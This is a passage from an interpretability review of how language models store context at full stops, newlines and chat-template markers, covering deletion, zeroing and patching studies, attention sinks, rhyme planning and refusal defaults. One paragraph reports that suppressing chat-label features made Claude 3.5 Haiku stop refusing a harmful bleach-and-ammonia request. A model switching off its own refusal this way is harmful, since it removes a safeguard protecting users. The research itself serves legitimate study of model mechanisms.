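| BABILong, Llama 3.2 3B | 42.0 | 37.7 | 33.4 | 32.2 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
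| BABILong, Mistral 7B v0.1 | 37.3 | 32.2 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 36.8 | 31.2 |
| BABILong, Llama 3 8B | 38.8 | 35.9 | 33.1 | 30.7 | 38.9 | 36.0 |
| BABILong, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.6 | 33.3 | 32.6 | 32.2 | 34.8 | 30.8 |

Removing punctuation lowered scores by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on MMLU and by 2.9 to 5.1 on BABILong. The larger drop on long texts is consistent with punctuation storing context, but also with long texts being harder to follow without sentence boundaries.

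Deletion changes too many things at once to show which of these explanations is correct. Deleting a full stop shifts the later tokens, leaves the ungrammatical "The Space Needle is a tower It is in the city of", and may change how the tokenizer splits the neighbouring text. A rule that removes every full stop also turns 3.5 into 35. Deleting stop words is worse, since many standard lists include "not", and removing that word can reverse a question's meaning.

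Some results also fit poorly with lost storage as the main cause of the damage. Determiners were among the tokens with the most recoverable context, yet removing articles lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.5 points and made no real difference to Llama 3 8B on BABILong. On BABILong, GPT-4o's selective removal lowered Mistral's and Qwen's scores slightly more than removing all stop words and punctuation did. If the damage came from lost storage, removing fewer tokens should have done less harm. GPT-4o may have made other mistakes while editing such long texts, or partly edited text may be especially unfamiliar to the models.

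Deletion tests can also underestimate how much context a full stop stores, because the model may gather the same information at the next word instead. Similarly, Llama's attention sink re-forms on the first word when the start token is missing.

### Keeping the punctuation and hiding the words

A cleaner method is to leave the text intact and limit what later tokens can attend to. *SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) did this to save memory. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, with no further training, it let each token attend only to the first three tokens, the nearest 256 tokens, and all earlier separators, such as full stops, commas and newlines. Tokens could therefore attend to the separators after distant words, but not to the words themselves.

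On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 77.2%, compared with 77.8% for normal attention. A version without distant separators, but with a wider window of 380 tokens so that it used about as much memory, reached 70.9%. On MMLU, accuracy was 64.7%, compared with 65.7% for normal attention and 63.4% for the version without distant separators. Chen and colleagues also tried keeping one token at regular intervals instead of the separators, and this did significantly worse, so it isn't enough to keep a few tokens from each part of the text.

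The GSM8K result is less impressive than it looks because each prompt had eight worked examples before the question. The question was probably within the nearest 256 tokens most of the time, so the separators mainly had to preserve the examples. A test with a single fact hidden in a long text is more convincing. The model found the fact in most cases with the separators and failed without them.

These experiments show that separators can supply information about a distant clause when the model has no other access to that clause. They leave open whether the model relies on separators when the clause's words are also available.

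### Zeroing punctuation in a reasoning task

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) asked in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* whether punctuation is necessary and sufficient for a model's answer. They used RuleTaker, a set of small logic problems such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", which a model must answer with true, false or unknown. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the task, and all three reached at least 93% accuracy.

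The tests work on the output of one layer at a time:

- To test necessity, they set the states at the full stops, the question mark or both to zero. If accuracy collapses, the model needed those states.
- To test sufficiency, they kept only those states and set all the others to zero. If accuracy stays high, those states were enough.

They also replaced the first full stop's state with its counterpart from a different problem and measured how often the answer matched the other problem. Layers are numbered from 0.

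| Model | Layers where punctuation is sufficient | Layers where it is also necessary | Swapping the first full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7 to 11 | Five of twelve | Largest effect at layer 4 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | First and last | First | About 60% at layer 4, about 20% elsewhere |
| Gemma 2B | 12, 15 and 17 | None | Negligible effect |

In GPT-2, the question mark alone was necessary and sufficient at layer 4 and in the last five layers. The full stops were necessary in layers 0 to 4 but not sufficient there.

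Much of the question mark's importance may come from its position. It is the last token in the published examples, so its final state probably has to be necessary and sufficient, for the same reason that a colon at the end of a factual prompt scores highly in causal tracing. Position wouldn't explain why the question mark was sufficient at layer 4. That result is also puzzling because the question mark was apparently not sufficient at layers 5 and 6, but was again from layer 7. It seems unlikely that the information disappeared and came back. The layers may differ in how well they process a prompt made almost entirely of zeros.

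Chauhan's group also report high accuracy when they kept only the full stops at layer 7, and suggest that information moves from the full stops to the question mark there. But if the question comes last, the causal mask prevents earlier full stops from containing information about it, so setting all the question's states to zero would leave the model without information about what was asked. A baseline given the facts and rules without the question would show how much of this accuracy comes from guessable answers.

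The DeepSeek result has a similar problem. If a model computes its answer from one position after the last layer, punctuation in that layer should be both necessary and sufficient when it includes that position, and neither otherwise. In DeepSeek it was sufficient but not necessary, so the model may combine several positions to produce its answer, or the measurement may be wrong.

### The dilution effect

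Keeping only the question mark at layer 4 of GPT-2 gave high accuracy, while zeroing only the full stops gave low accuracy, although the question mark was intact both times. Chauhan and colleagues suspected that the other words "dilute" the question mark. To test this, they kept the full stops at zero and restored the real values of one in 15, one in five, half, and then four in five of the other tokens. Accuracy started high and fell gradually as they restored more tokens.

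This makes some sense because a head's output is a weighted average. Zeroed positions all have the same state and can add little more than a constant. Real words add content that can outweigh the question mark's. If the full stops normally limit the effect of that content, removing them would increase it.

A full stop could do this by supplying a summary of its clause, or by acting as a sink that takes weight away from other words. The dilution test does not distinguish between the two. In GPT-2, the summary is the better guess, because *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found massive activations only at the first position in that model.

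Their work also shows that zeroing can make values seem necessary even when they contain almost no information about the prompt. In Llama 2 7B, they set four extremely large values to zero in a single layer, at the first token and the first full stop or newline. Average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69.0% to 36.8%, and the model's predictions of ordinary text became useless. When they instead set the same values to their averages over many texts, accuracy was 68.9%.

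### Swapping in a comma from another prompt

Activation patching avoids most of these problems when the two prompts have the same grammar, length and punctuation but different content. The new state is one the model really produces at a comma, so inserting it shouldn't disrupt the model. If the state contains nothing about the clause, the swap has no effect.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) provide an early example in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They gave Pythia 2.8B short stories about how two people feel about parties, as in "John hates parties,". The prompt ended with "John feels very", and they measured the logit difference between "excited" and "nervous". They then replaced the value vectors with those from a story with the opposite feelings.

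| Value vectors replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole phrase, including the comma | −75% |
| The words before the comma, with the comma's values unchanged | −38% |
| The commas alone | −37% |

The commas mattered about as much as all the words before them. Tigges and colleagues call this a "summarization motif", in which the model gathers information about a clause at a token with no emotional content and later copies it from there.

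They froze the attention weights during these swaps, so the effect can't come from changes in where the heads attend. A sink that only absorbs attention weight would score close to zero. But freezing also prevents the heads from attending to other tokens instead, so the −37% doesn't show how well the model could perform without the commas.

Punctuation mattered more as distance grew. In a version where each preference ended with a full stop, swapping the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the phrases. With 22 irrelevant tokens added after each preference, the ratio rose to 1.15. Tests on a short prompt like the Space Needle one may therefore underestimate how much a model uses punctuation in longer texts.

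The same pattern held in real film reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly. Removing the direction that represents sentiment from every token reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%, and removing it only at commas reduced accuracy to 82%, nearly half of the loss. Measured by logit difference, the commas' share was smaller, at 18% out of 71%, or about a quarter. Replacing each comma's whole state with the average comma state reduced accuracy by 19 points, so the effect depended on differences between the commas' states.

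The swaps in the RuleTaker study are also stronger evidence than its zeroing tests. In DeepSeek, swapping the first full stop at layer 4 made about 60% of answers match the answer to the other problem. Swapping the whole first sentence without its full stop had a strong effect in the early layers and a much weaker one from about layer 4. This suggests that the model moves information about the sentence to the full stop in its first few layers. Zeroing had suggested that DeepSeek hardly needs punctuation. The two results can be consistent if the full stop stores information that the model also keeps elsewhere.

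Gemma's insensitivity is harder to explain. Chauhan's group suggest that it may come from Gemma's longer context window, but their own comparison lists a shorter window for Gemma (8,000 tokens) than for DeepSeek (16,000). They also mention that Gemma was trained to imitate a larger model. Another possible explanation, which they did not test, is that the first full stop acts as a sink in Gemma.

### Full stops after factual statements

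Experiments on factual statements also suggest that punctuation stores context. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) patched states between prompts containing false and true statements, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada." and the same sentence about Toronto, each followed by "This statement is:". One group of states that affected the model's verdict was at the statement's last word and full stop. The largest Llama model showed this behaviour less consistently, depending on the context.

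This makes the full stop a useful place to look for a judgement about a fact. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares pairs of sentences that differ only in their last word, like "The Space Needle is in Seattle." and "The Space Needle is in Boston." At the last word, the model's states differ partly because the city names differ. The full stop is the same token in both sentences, so any difference between its states must come from the earlier words. Excluding the full stop because it is punctuation would remove this control.

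In these prompts, the statement already contains the answer and the model only has to judge the statement, so neither study shows that a model stores "Seattle" at a full stop before the city appears in the text.

### Why some full stops are sinks

Which delimiters become sinks depends on the model. Sun and colleagues sorted models by where they found massive activations:

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
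|---|---|
| First token only | GPT-2, MPT, Llama 2 13B |
| First token and the first full stop or newline | Llama 2 7B |
| First token, delimiters, and some words such as "and" or "of" | Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Falcon 40B, Phi-2 |

They suggest that a delimiter can hold a constant with little loss of information because delimiters carry little meaning. A noun that became a sink could lose information needed for prediction. In their account, the massive activations appear only after a few layers, by which time whatever meaning the delimiter had may have been copied to other tokens.

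The first delimiter can still act as a sink when a text begins with a start token. According to *House of Cards* (2024), adding a start token to a text in Llama 2 7B removes the massive activations from the first word, "Summer", but not from the first full stop. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports sinks at both the start token and the first delimiter on ordinary prose in Llama 2 7B and OLMo, but only at the start token in Llama 3.1 8B. It suggests that this is because Llama 3.1 was trained on far more computer code, where delimiters carry meaning and so make poor sinks. This is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways.

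Newer models can also develop sinks further into a text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found that in Qwen3 14B, about 20% of these later sinks were newlines and 4% were commas, with many digits among the rest. Replacing a future sink's early states with those of an average uninformative token often prevented the sink from forming. So neither a token's type nor its position is enough to identify a sink.

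### Telling the two roles apart

After normalisation, a sink's state should barely depend on the clause before it, as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports for tokens with massive activations. A researcher can therefore collect the full stop's normalised state after many different clauses and check how similar the states are. Interventions give a more direct answer:

| Change to the full stop's state | If it is only a sink | If it stores the clause |
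|---|---|---|
| Set it to zero | Often a large effect | Often a large effect |
| Replace it with its average over many prompts | Little effect | A noticeable effect |
| Replace it with the state after a different clause | Little effect | The output shifts towards the other clause |

The average has to come from full stops in the same role. In Llama 2 7B, averaging the first full stop with later ones would produce massive activations of an unusual size, and the resulting damage could be mistaken for the effect of losing information.

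A single full stop may also both store information about its clause and act as an attention sink. Suppose its state has 4,096 values, one of them 1,000 and the rest about 0.5. Normalisation in Llama models divides each value by the root mean square, here about 15.6, so the ordinary values shrink to about 0.03. Without the massive activation, they would be about 1. The information about the clause remains, but attention heads receive it at about a thirtieth of its usual strength. McCoy and colleagues rescaled every dimension before decoding to stop a few large ones from dominating. Their network could therefore recover information from a sink even if the model itself can barely use that information.

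A researcher could run the prompt "The Space Needle is a tower. It is in the city of" and swap in states from a matched prompt about the Eiffel Tower. One swap would replace the subject's states while holding the full stop's state fixed, and a second would replace only the full stop's state. If the full stop stores the subject's identity and the model uses that information, the second swap should make "Seattle" less likely and "Paris" more likely. The effect may be small, because the model can still attend to the words "Space Needle". Repeating the second swap with more text between the two sentences would test whether the model relies more on the full stop as the name gets further away.

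## Newlines and chat markers that shape the answer

A full stop can store information about the clause before it. A newline can also hold a word that the model has not written yet, and chat markers can help determine whether the model answers at all. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report one example of the newline effect and one of the chat-marker effect in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built attribution graphs using a transcoder with 30 million features, then tested the graphs by changing features in the model itself. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so both examples were selected from the successes.

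### A rhyme word at the newline

The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Claude finished with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" when it always chose the most likely next token.

Lindsey and colleagues expected to find improvisation, in which the model writes most of the line and looks for a rhyme only at the end. Instead, the graph showed this path:

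1. Features at "it" activate features for words that rhyme with it.
2. The rhyme features activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the newline before the second line.
3. The candidate features promote "say rabbit" features at "starving", the last token before the rhyme.
4. The "say rabbit" features raise the probability of "rabbit".

The researchers then changed features at the newline and recorded how the model completed "His hunger was like a starving".

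| Change at the newline | Most likely endings |
|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% |
| Suppress both and add "green", a feature from another poem | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14% |
| Suppress the rhyme sound | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% |
| Replace the rhyme sound with "ee" | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% |

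Without the rhyme sound, the model still named animals, but the names no longer rhymed. So the sound and the meaning seem at least partly separate.

When the researchers tried the "green" change at each token in turn, it worked only at the newline. Several words separate the newline from the rhyme, so the newline's effect on the rhyme can't be the last-position effect from causal tracing.

The newline also influenced the words before the rhyme. With the prompt cut off at "His hunger was", suppressing "rabbit" changed the rest of the line from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit". In another test, the model wrote the whole second line 500 times with both candidates suppressed and "green" added, and 73% of the lines ended in "green".

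Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. Since 70% of 25 is not a whole number, the figure probably covers both injections, or 35 of 50 cases. It may be slightly too high, because one of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

The 70% figure measures how well an injected word can control the line, not how often Claude plans its rhymes. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some words, or that the model may not always plan.

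### The newline in other models

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for the same effect in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the final rhyme. Injecting a rhyme word had its effect at the last token in six of seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, and one token earlier in the seventh. It had no effect at the newline in any of them.

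This is partly a result of the method. Jacopin could not make attribution graphs for these transcoders, so he chose features that directly promote a rhyme word. Such features naturally work best next to the output. Even random features had their largest effects there, though those effects were far weaker. The rhyme-promoting features may also be the wrong ones for finding a plan.

When the prompt ended at the newline and the model had to write the whole line, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. The rhyme six words later did not change. In Claude, the same kind of injection changed the end of the line. These small models therefore used the newline to predict the next word rather than to store a later one.

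Jacopin's last test is the most convincing because it needs no transcoder. It replaced the newline's entire state at every layer with the newline's state from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines switched to the new rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement. The test could have detected an effect of about 1.4%. But it left the rhyming word at the end of the previous line unchanged, and the model may have taken the rhyme from that word.

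The newline's effect on rhyme varies among larger models. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that steering at either the last word of the first line or the newline after it could change the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B, but steering at the newline did not work in Llama 3.1 8B. One Gemma feature for words like "night" and "light" is also active at the newline after a couplet's first line, but not after its second, when no rhyme is due. This makes it less likely that the feature's activity at the newline is only carried over from the previous word.

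*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used 1,000 couplets to train probes, small networks meant to read information from a model's states. It found rhyme information concentrated at the last word of the first line and at the newline. Among the smaller Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, the information at the newline emerged only as size increased. The probes, like the reconstructions from full stops, do not show that the model uses this information. The graphs in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) suggest that even the larger Qwen3 models begin the second line with little planning.

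So the evidence for a planned word at the newline is good in Claude 3.5 Haiku, mixed in mid-sized open models and largely absent in small ones. Skipping newlines might not affect the findings of a study of Llama 3.2 1B, but it might hide the main finding in a study of Claude.

### A default of not answering

The second example concerns Michael Batkin, whom Claude does not recognise. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed pickleball. When a user asked in a chat, "Which sport does Michael Batkin play? Answer in one word.", it apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of him.

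The graph for the first word of the apology, together with one for the same question about Michael Jordan, suggests the following path:

1. Features that respond to the chat format, with its "Human" and "Assistant" labels, activate a group of "can't answer" features. They appear to do so in any chat, so not answering is the default.
2. The name "Michael Batkin" activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
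3. Sports features promote the names of sports, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them, and the model begins its apology with "I".
4. In the other prompt, features for Michael Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress both the "unknown name" and the "can't answer" features.
5. With the default suppressed, "say basketball" features determine the answer.

The researchers tested three of these groups in both prompts. The table gives the most likely first words of the reply.

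| Question about | Change | Most likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | Start of a refusal, 99.7% |
| Batkin | Suppress "can't answer" | Chess 39%, tennis 11.5% |
| Batkin | Activate "known answer" | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, refusal 9% |
| Batkin | Suppress "unknown name" | Chess 88% |
| Jordan | None | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | Activate "can't answer" | Refusal 54%, basketball 34% |
| Jordan | Suppress "known answer" | Words such as "Hypothetical" or "Playoffs", 91% |
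| Jordan | Activate "unknown name" | Basketball 99% |

Most of these results fit the proposed path, but the last one does not, because the "unknown name" features did not produce a refusal for Jordan even at 20 times normal strength. Many of the other changes were also very large, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

None of the changes in the table targets the chat-format features, so step 1 has less support than the others. The evidence for it is the graph and the contrast between the pickleball guess and the apology. But the prompts that produced those two responses differ in wording as well as format. "Plays the sport of" practically has to be followed by a sport, whereas the model can decline to answer a question.

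A more direct test used a prompt asking for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Claude normally refuses this request, but when the researchers suppressed the features for the "Human" and "Assistant" labels, it wrote a warning instead. This shows that format features can cause a refusal, though refusing a harmful request may work differently from admitting ignorance.

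### What a study of recall could miss

The default seems to depend on whether the model recognises the name, not on whether it can recall the fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. Asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined without any intervention. Strongly activating the same features made it invent a work called "The Batson Principle".

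This matters for any experiment that measures recall by the probability of the right answer. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that "Basketball" and a refusal are the only possible replies, with raw scores *b* and *r*:

P(Basketball) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r* − *b*))

With *b* = 5 and *r* = −3, the probability is above 99.9%. Suppose an intervention stops the model from recognising Jordan's name as familiar but leaves the link to basketball intact. The default is no longer suppressed, so *r* rises to 7 and the probability falls to 12%. The model would appear to have lost the fact, although the score for basketball is still 5.

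In this case, the difference between the scores for "Basketball" and a wrong sport, such as "Baseball", would not change. Researchers can therefore measure separately whether the model answers and which answer it scores higher. In causal tracing with a chat prompt, adding noise to the subject could affect both.

Deleting the chat markers may remove the default, so that the model guesses a sport for Batkin and the researcher mistakes the guess for recall. Omitting the markers' attribution scores leaves the default in place but hides its source. Swapping states between the Jordan and Batkin prompts would not reveal the source either, because both runs use the same format.

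A default of this kind might also account for some of the 36% of attribution that chat-format tokens received in Nguyen's test, but the published scores can't separate its effect from that of an attention sink.

### What chat training adds

Chat training turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that answers users. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, looked for features that this training had introduced in Gemma 2 2B. They used a crosscoder, a network that describes the states of two models with one shared set of features. Each feature has a separate vector for each model. If the vectors have lengths *c* in the chat model and *b* in the base model, the comparison is:

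*D* = ½ × (1 + (*c* − *b*) / max(*c*, *b*))

*D* is 0.5 when the lengths are equal and 1 when the base model's vector has length zero. Minder and colleagues count a feature as chat-only when *D* is at least 0.9.

A feature can have a low *b* even when the base model has it, because the original way of training crosscoders penalises long vectors and can shrink *b* to zero. Minder and colleagues found that this had happened to many supposedly chat-only features. When they trained crosscoders by limiting how many features are active at once instead, most of the chat-only features they found appeared to be genuine.

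Of these features, 40% were active mainly on template tokens. That alone does not show that the template tokens affect the output, so the researchers built a hybrid of the two models:

1. They ran both models on 512 conversations and recorded the states at layer 13, the middle of the network.
2. They kept the chat model's states at the template tokens and used the base model's states everywhere else.
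3. They passed this mixture through the remaining layers of the chat model.
4. They compared the resulting predictions with those of the unmodified chat model.

The measure was KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. It was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over nine tokens near the start, where the two models differ most.

For comparison, Minder and colleagues ranked 3,176 features by how specific they were to the chat model. Adding the top half to the base model's states at all positions closed 50% of the gap over the same nine tokens. Keeping the chat model's states only at the template tokens closed as much of the gap or slightly more. So roughly half of the early difference between the models appears to pass through a few formatting tokens.

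The nine tokens are the second through tenth of the response. Minder and colleagues left out the first because the model predicts it directly from the last template token, where the hybrid already has the chat model's state, so the match on that first token would have been almost perfect by construction.

Even so, the test does not show what the template tokens contribute. By layer 13, a marker after the user's question can contain information the chat model has computed about the question. For example, one chat-only feature responds to personal questions. Its highest activation is 57.1 for "When were you scared?" and 15.7 for "When are people scared?" If a feature like this is active on a marker, the marker carries information about the question as well as the format.

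Another possibility is that the base model's states are especially unsuitable at the template tokens, because the base model probably had little training on them. If so, using the chat model's states there may repair a problem that the hybrid created. The opposite hybrid, with base states only at the template tokens, would help show how much the chat model relies on those positions.

### Three causes of a high score

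A marker can therefore have a large effect because it signals the format, it stores a result computed from earlier text, or the model reads its answer from that position. Replacing the marker's state should produce a different result in each case. The table uses the chat question about Batkin.

| Cause | Replacement state | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Signals the format | The state at the same position when plain labels, such as "Q" and "A", replace the chat markers | Refusal becomes less likely and a guess more likely |
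| Stores a result | The state of the same marker in the question about Jordan, at a marker with more text after it | The model becomes more likely to name a sport |
| Is the position from which the model reads the answer | The last marker's late-layer state in the question about Jordan, first as the prompt ends and then with "The answer is" added to both prompts | The large effect moves from the marker to "is" |

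"Batkin" takes two tokens in Claude's tokenizer, so the familiar name should also take two to keep the positions aligned.

The first comparison needs a control, because a state from a plain prompt may disrupt the model by not fitting its surroundings. As with full stops, the researcher can also insert the marker's average state, computed over many unrelated chat questions. If this changes the reply, that would suggest the marker stores something about Batkin.

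The words added in the third comparison, "The answer is", may also change the answer, because they make the model more likely to name a sport, much as "plays the sport of" does. The researcher therefore needs to measure the unmodified reply with and without those words, and compare each replacement with its own baseline.

One marker can have more than one of these roles. The model always predicts the first word of its reply at the last token of a chat prompt, but in earlier layers the same token may also signal the format or encode a judgement about the name. Changing a few layers at a time would help show where each effect begins.

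Claude's newline fits the second cause best. Changing it affected a word several tokens later, and the effect depended on which word the researchers suppressed or injected. But they injected features at artificial strengths, so a swap like Jacopin's, using real newline states from two matched poems, would be a stronger test.
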